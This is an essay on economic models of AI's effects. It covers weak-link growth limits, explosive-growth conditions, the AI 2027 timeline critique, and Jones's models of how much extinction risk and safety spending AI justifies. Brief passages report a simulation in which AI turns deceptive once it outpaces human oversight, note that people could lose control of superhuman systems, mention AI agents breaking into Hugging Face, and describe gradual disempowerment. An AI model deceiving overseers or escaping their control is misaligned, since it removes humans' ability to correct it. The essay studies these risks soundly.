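Most economists who study growth expect nothing like a two-week doubling. Jones (2026) explains why in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet may have kept that rate from falling, but they didn't raise it. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the economists who use it are not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can then invert it almost instantly.

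Choosing the matrix is a weak link, a task that is hard to automate and so limits total output no matter how fast the other tasks improve. The rubber seal that failed on *Challenger* was also a weak link, because excellent engines could not make up for it.

Economists model such an economy with a formula for tasks that are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the others. With two tasks, the formula looks like this.

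Y = (a₁X₁^p + a₂X₂^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done, and a₁ and a₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. The tasks are complements when σ is below 1. Jones uses a σ of one half, so p is −1. If the tasks also have equal weights, the formula becomes much simpler.

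Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

If both tasks start at 1, output is also 1. If AI raises the first task to 10 and people keep doing the second at the old rate, output is 1 divided by 0.55, or 1.82. If AI raises the first task to 100, output is 1.98. As the first task grows without limit, its term in the formula approaches zero and output approaches 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, so even unlimited progress in half the work only doubles output.

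If AI can do a share s of the work in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. The table compares Jones's formula with the rule behind Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, which multiplies a task's share of the economy by the cost saving, here 100%.

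| Share of work with unlimited output | Gain by simple multiplication | Gain with weak links |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 900% |
| 99% | 99% | 9,900% |
| 100% | 100% | No limit |

The two methods give similar results for small changes, but nearly all the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Automating the first 90% of the work multiplies output by ten, the next 9% multiplies it by ten again, and the last 1% removes the limit on output. An economy could therefore automate half its work with fairly modest results and still be heading for explosive growth.

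The gains would be larger if the example let workers switch tasks. When a machine takes over the first task, the people who used to do it become available for the second. If all of them can switch, the second task doubles as well, and output quadruples. It is optimistic to assume that every worker could make a change like retraining from accountant to nurse, but over several decades many people would move.

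The result also depends heavily on σ. If AI could do unlimited amounts of half the work, output would rise by only 19% with a σ of 0.2, but it would be 16 times as high with a σ of 0.8. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labor as a whole. That supports Jones's choice, though the estimate comes from an economy in which machines could do little cognitive work.

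### What economists forecast

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, used this framework to simulate the future. They first calculated that if the United States had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have had essentially no productivity growth from then to 2023. In their account, automation matters so much because it moves work from people to machines, which improve faster.

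Even so, their simulated economy speeds up very gradually. Output per person is only 4% higher by 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19% higher by 2060. They consider three long-run futures, which look very similar for the next 75 years. In one, machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The third lies between these two.

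These numbers are less reliable than they look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past, and they marked the January draft "very preliminary". In a newer draft, they reduce the gap between the yearly productivity growth of machines and of people from at least five percentage points to at least three, but still find the acceleration "remarkably slow". The bigger problem, which Bayesian Investor also raises in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), is that they calibrated the model to past automation, and AI may spread through the economy much faster than tractors or elevators did. In the fastest case Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30%.

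Other economists' forecasts are mostly modest too. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid Acemoglu's calculation with different inputs and found that AI would raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. Anthropic's research institute published that paper, and Jones has been an Anthropic employee since the end of June. The company approached him after he had finished the article on weak links, so the job can't explain the article's caution.

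Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. That is fair, but economists also disagree with each other about how long the bottlenecks will last.

### When research speeds itself up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when growth would explode despite the diminishing returns that Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of leaving out. Two feedback loops raise growth. In the technological loop, better AI does better research, which improves AI and other technologies. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

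A simplified example shows when progress would speed up and when it would slow down. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and its first doubling in quality takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, but AI is twice as productive each time, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The times shrink so quickly that the total stays under four years, however many doublings there are. If each doubling instead required 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress would slow down.

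With the economic loop included, suppose each doubling also earned enough money to buy 40% more computing power. AI could then do 2.8 times as much research as before. Even if each doubling needed 2.5 times the work of the last, the second would take less than 11 months, and progress would speed up again. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly says that growth explodes if every dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

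Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. They assumed that software research was fully automated but that only 5% of the work in other sectors was. Within six years the model reached a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite growth. A real economy can't grow infinitely, because it would run short of energy, materials or land, but it could change beyond recognition before reaching those limits.

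In the same paper, an explosion can still occur despite weak links if automation advances fast enough. The economists who predict an explosion and those who predict 4% by 2040 are therefore using similar models with different assumptions about speed. The crucial quantities, such as how much harder each improvement in AI is to find than the last, are hard to measure until AI research is largely automated.

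### Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen expects historic upheaval but predicts that American growth will rise only from 2% to about 2.5% a year. He attributes the small increase to "human bottlenecks", according to the description of his May 2026 talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He predicts two big new kinds of job, running experiments and gathering data for AI. Both are weak links that somebody would pay people to work on.

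Growth of 2.5% a year is compatible with upheaval. Americans went from horses to moon landings within a century while their economy grew about 2% a year. An extra half point of growth also matters more than it sounds. Cowen calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, since a larger economy can support a larger public debt.

Bottlenecks alone don't produce a growth rate as low as Cowen's, though. Suppose half the economy grows by 20% a year and the other half by 2%, with Jones's σ of one half. Total growth is about 10% in the first year, then falls as the slow half becomes the constraint. By the twenty-first year it is down to 2.6%, close to Cowen's figure, but output has already doubled in the first ten years. To get 2.5% from the start, Cowen has to assume that the fast half will grow by only about 3%. That assumption is a forecast about how slowly organizations will change. He knows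 a lot about organizations, but the forecast doesn't follow from the existence of bottlenecks.

Cowen has given his own reason to be wary of such judgments. His 2026 monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, is about marginalism, the habit of analyzing a decision by asking what one more hour or dollar would change. Economists adopted it in the 1870s, and the last chapter predicts that it will dwindle. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), Cowen laments in that chapter that the intuitions marginalism gave economists no longer seem to work. He points out that the builders of language models mostly "ignored linguists and philosophers, and that also means ignoring their intuitions", and succeeded beyond almost everyone's expectations.

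Cowen is writing about research methods and doesn't say that economists are wrong about growth. But marginal reasoning works best for small changes. Multiplying shares by savings gives the right answer when AI takes over 2% of the work and is off by a factor of a hundred when it takes over 99%. An economist whose instincts come from studying small changes could be right about AI's effects for many years and then badly wrong.

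### Slow growth in output and fast growth in danger

Jones warns that although weak links slow the benefits of AI, they may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. In his formula, with two equally weighted tasks, improving one tenfold raises output by 82%. Cutting one to a tenth of its old level lowers output by 82%, and cutting it to zero leaves no output. Making the economy much richer therefore requires improving nearly every task, but an attacker can wreck it by choosing the easiest one to disable. Jones gives the examples of a bad actor using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

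Dangerous abilities can also grow much faster than the economy. The Huxiu translation of Jones's article cites tests by the AI safety group METR of how long a software project AI can complete by itself half the time, measured by how long a person would need. That length was nine seconds in 2020 and about 11 minutes in June 2024. It then doubled six times in two years, reaching 12 hours by the middle of 2026. An AI that can complete projects this long can also carry out equally long efforts to break into other people's software.

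AI research is a small part of the economy, so it can speed up while most other work stays the same. It has its own weak links, including the supply of chips and the time experiments take, but it doesn't have to wait for construction or the courts to automate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, and that people could lose control of superhuman systems. National output might show little sign of the acceleration until late in the process.

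Gradual change has advantages for safety because it gives people warnings and failures they can survive and learn from, as they did when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that researchers would have to prepare every safety measure before a sudden takeoff, without any trial and error. But it also describes a drawback of gradual change, which is that political and economic competition among many parties would largely determine the outcome, so there would be plenty of chances to influence events but "no real locus of control".

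Such competition could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and their coauthors describe. A bank lets AI approve loans because its competitors do, and an army lets AI choose targets because its enemies do. Any bank or army could go back to human decisions, but it would fall behind if it did so alone. Hanson argues that ideas spread too widely for one project to win, but that spread would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because it keeps everyone competing.

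Weak links give some protection while they last. Jones and Tonetti find that if people keep a few tasks forever, labor's share of income eventually rises to 100%, because human work is the only thing still scarce. If machines take over every task, labor's share falls to zero. While weak links remain, a government needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it has to take some account of what they want. Under full automation, it could get its revenue, and perhaps its soldiers, from machines.

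The two worlds might look much alike for most of this century, with output growing a little faster than before, which would make warnings hard to sustain. In the 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson worried that if too many people raise the alarm about AI too early, the public will have learned to dismiss such fears by the time the danger is acute.

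## Cowen's demand for a formal model, and the economists who built one

Hanson worried about the timing of warnings, while Cowen objected that they lacked a formal model. In *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an EconTalk interview released on May 15, 2023, he said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes his conclusion that in about twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." He said anyone can check models of Covid and climate change against data and decide whether to believe them. He invited people worried about AI to join "the discourse of science".

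Taken literally, Cowen's complaint was wrong. Gans had published his model of the paper-clip machine in 2017, though its conclusion was reassuring. In 2020 Aschenbrenner had written a growth model in which new technology endangers humanity. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken the case for expecting an AI takeover into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. But Cowen was right that people who feared AI relied mostly on essays, and nobody had tested any of these models against data.

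It is hard to see how economists could test a forecast of human extinction. Epidemics recur, so a modeler can compare a forecast with the next outbreak, but extinction would happen only once and nobody would be left to check. Nuclear war has a similar problem, since physicists can model the blast and fallout well but nobody has a tested model of how likely leaders are to start a war.

One reader of the forum post built a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then much worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. He sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not evidence. That seems fair, because the result came from assumptions the reader had chosen. Another commenter thought any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge", a phrase of Hayek's that is awkward for Cowen. Still, a model of something that has never happened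 can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises and which premise matters most, though not how probable the event is.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may then kill everyone. The group backed the story with several research appendices and a computer simulation. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

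That June, a computational physicist writing as titotal criticized the simulation in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simulation estimates when AI will do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One version starts with AI that can reliably complete 15-minute tasks. The length of task it can complete first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

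With those numbers, an infinite number of doublings takes 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). The curve therefore reaches infinity before the end of 2029, whatever length of task AI can do at the start. A Reddit user reran the simulation with AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work, 60 billion times less than in the original, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the curve would take 90 months to reach infinity instead of 45.

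Cowen quoted the critique in the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). He had been saying for years that talk of AI doom "needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he considered the episode a vindication.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal's critique was itself peer review. The forecasters had published their work and code, a qualified stranger had found mistakes, and they had agreed to fix some of them. Mowshowitz accepted several of titotal's points, including that the forecast needed more uncertainty, but added that more uncertainty makes both very fast and very slow progress more likely.

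Journal review would have had the clear advantage of coming before publication. A referee who tried an absurd starting value, or asked where the 10% came from, would have found the main faults before a million people saw the website. The forecasters said that hundreds of people had reviewed their text, but some saw only parts of it. Journals are slow, though, and Jones took about a year and a half to get from a public lecture on AI risk to a published article, which is too long for a forecast about 2027.

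Neither kind of review could establish whether the forecast was right. According to titotal, the doubling time had averaged seven months since 2019, and the recent speedup might have been temporary. METR's later results, about one doubling every four months, suggest that the speedup has lasted, but they don't show whether the doubling time is steady or shrinking. Over eighteen months, a steady doubling time of 4.5 months gives four doublings, and the shrinking one gives nearly five.

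The simulation is also not the model Cowen asked for in 2023. It estimates when AI will become very capable, so mistakes in it aren't evidence of whether such AI would be deadly.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Eleven days after Cowen's interview came out, the Stanford economist Charles Jones gave a lecture on growth and existential risk, according to notes by Markus' Academy (2025), an online series based at Princeton. Jones (2023) released the work that November as *The A.I. Dilemma*, and a refereed journal, *American Economic Review: Insights*, published it in December 2024. Jones assumes that AI brings both faster growth and a chance of extinction, and asks how much of that chance is worth accepting. He doesn't try to explain how the extinction would happen.

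The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility is a number for how good someone's life is. Jones tries several formulas for utility, including these two, in which c is consumption per person as a multiple of today's American average.

Logarithmic utility: u = 6 + log c

Bounded utility: u = 7 − 1/c

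Both formulas assign 6 units of utility to an average American today and zero to death. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 units, however rich people already are. With bounded utility, the first doubling adds half a unit, and even infinite wealth would add only one, because utility cannot exceed 7.

The 6 is estimated from data. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. That is $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

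Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the gain is at least as large as the expected loss.

g ≥ δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. In the first year, people gain 10% of their consumption and their expected loss is 1% times 6, or 6%, so they should go ahead. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

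Two standard ways of describing the value of money lead to very different recommendations about the same technology. With logarithmic utility, v equals 6 + log c and reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and brings the total chance of extinction to 33%. With bounded utility, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, which takes four and a half years and brings the total risk to about 4%.

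If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so people should never start, whichever formula they use. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

He also points out that poor people have more reason to accept risk than rich ones. With bounded utility, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Most of the world is poorer than the average American, so a vote among everyone on Earth might favor more risk than a vote in California.

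In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once. If utility is bounded, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify only a limited risk. It would raise utility from 6 to 7, which would justify up to a one in seven chance of death if utility would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, which lowers Jones's limit to 7%. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing.

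Medical progress changes the acceptable risk of extinction more than economic growth does. If AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because the value of extra consumption falls much faster than the value of extra years of life. Anyone defending Cowen's case for taking the plunge should probably start with cures for cancer and heart disease rather than GDP.

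But this calculation compares using AI now with never using it. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay means that an additional 0.5% of the population dies. Leaving income aside, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. In his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people consider extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than he calculates.

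### Whether to spend 1% of GDP on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI regardless and asks what society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by staying home, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the yearly GDP per person of $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that comes to more than 5% of GDP a year, if the spending works.

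To allow for the chance that it doesn't, Jones multiplies three numbers, where s is the share of GDP to spend.

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that raising the safety budget by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. He then ran 10 million simulations of a fuller model, with a one-time risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. These calculations exclude future generations.

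The inputs to the two papers vary a great deal in quality.

| Input | Jones's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Income and consumption per person | $85,000 and $56,000 | Measured |
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | Measured |
| Value of a life | $10 million | Estimated, for example from extra pay in dangerous jobs |
| Curvature of utility | Logarithmic or bounded | Estimated, but estimates disagree |
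| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Assumed |
| Chance of extinction | 1% or 2% a year in one paper, 0% to 2% in total in the other | Assumed |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | Half | Assumed |
| Effect of spending one year's GDP | Removes half of that share | Assumed |

The March 2025 draft appears to overstate the case for spending. It recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In its central example, the risk is 1%, so spending a full year's GDP would lower it by a quarter of a percentage point. That would cost $85,000 per person and save $25,000 worth of life per person. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective, would return only about 40 cents each.

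The problem seems to be that Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life as a multiple of one year's, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. With that corrected, his central inputs justify no spending if the risk is 1%, and about 8% of GDP a year for a decade if it is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The abstract of the published chapter repeats that at least 1% of GDP is worth spending in most of the scenarios.

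That conclusion may still be right, because the assumption about effectiveness is only a guess. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Nobody knows whether it would, but current spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of that amount, and the best early projects might achieve far more per dollar than Jones assumes.

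According to Huxiu, Jones took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for Anthropic. He had written both papers well before then. At the end of the 2025 draft, he argues that AI companies impose large costs on everyone else and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Why fear of extinction can make people less careful

Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, and Klaus Prettner, of WU Vienna, studied a similar tradeoff in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Growiec and Prettner compared scenarios from extinction to great abundance and concluded that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to build the technology at all.

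Later that year, *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) described an obstacle to making those investments. People care less about the future if they might not live to see it. Parents can partly make up for their own deaths by leaving something to their children, but extinction kills the children too. So in a family that cares about its descendants as much as itself, and whose size stays constant, only the risk of extinction makes the future matter less. If that risk is 1% a year, $100 for the family in thirty years is worth $74 today. At 3%, it is worth $40.

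This weakens the case for any investment that takes a long time to pay off, including some in safety. At a constant risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect to last another 100 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds 11 years. At 3%, it can expect to last 33 years, and the same proportional cut adds fewer than four. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger can make people less willing to prevent it.

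They allow one exception, for a measure that people believe will lower the risk. That exception covers most of what AI safety advocates propose. Removing the danger completely is also worth more when the danger is greater, since a family facing a 3% yearly risk gains more from eliminating it than one facing 1%.

The paper is pure theory, and the effect on ordinary people's behavior may be small. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, so adding a percentage point for the risk of extinction would hardly change what they do. It would matter more to a government that discounts the future by 3%.

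Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell instead offer a reason to hurry. In a 2024 paper, they argue that humanity may be in a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technology but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on safety. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and ends once people are rich enough to fix it. If that takes 50 years, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving, and if faster growth cuts the wait to 25 years, the chance rises to 78%. But if each new invention carries its own risk, as advances in AI easily could, growing twice as fast may also double the yearly risk, and then the advantage disappears.

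### Why slow adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had already built a model that favors caution. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* appeared in 2024, in the same journal as Jones's article. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the harm over time. Jones notes that adoption should be slower if some of the damage is irreversible.

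A simplified example shows why adoption should also differ from one industry to another. Suppose using AI brings a gain of 10 in both translation and running the power grid, and there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, translation loses 20 and the grid loses 500. The expected result is a gain of 8 in translation and a loss of 40 on the grid, so translators should start now and grid operators should wait. If years of experience lower the chance of danger to 1%, the expected gain on the grid is 5, and grid operators should adopt AI too.

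A private power company that had to pay for only a tenth of the damage would expect a gain of 5 from the start and would adopt AI immediately. In her summary of the model, Ruan says that gradual adoption is best when companies don't have to pay for all the harm they might do. A tax or a rule could correct the company's incentives, but a single rule for every industry would hold back translation too much or the grid too little.

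Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Their paper is mainly about misuse, and the result doesn't depend on machines having aims of their own. The result fits Acemoglu's general view that people should choose the direction of technology, and it shows he could take uncertain and irreversible harm seriously while doubting that superintelligence was near.

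### What the models leave to judgment

These papers count against the idea that training in economics makes people dismiss existential risk. In them, economists used standard tools, such as the falling value of extra income and the price of a life, and several concluded that society should slow down or spend more on safety. Other economists also think AI could become very powerful. According to the Cato Institute, Cowen joined Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and hundreds of other economists, researchers and technologists in 2026 in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The statement concerns wealth and jobs, however, not extinction.

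But the economists who studied extinction are a small group and may already have been worried about it. Thompson observes that economists have written little about existential risk from AI, and that most of this work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would do harm. He and Gans come closer to what Cowen asked for, because they model what the machine would do and why.

In Jones's papers, the reader has to supply the probability of extinction. A reader who puts it at 5% can justify an enormous safety budget, while one who puts it at one in 100,000 can conclude from the same equations that eliminating the risk is worth about $100 a person. Cowen would also have to choose a probability before he could use the equations to defend going ahead with AI development.
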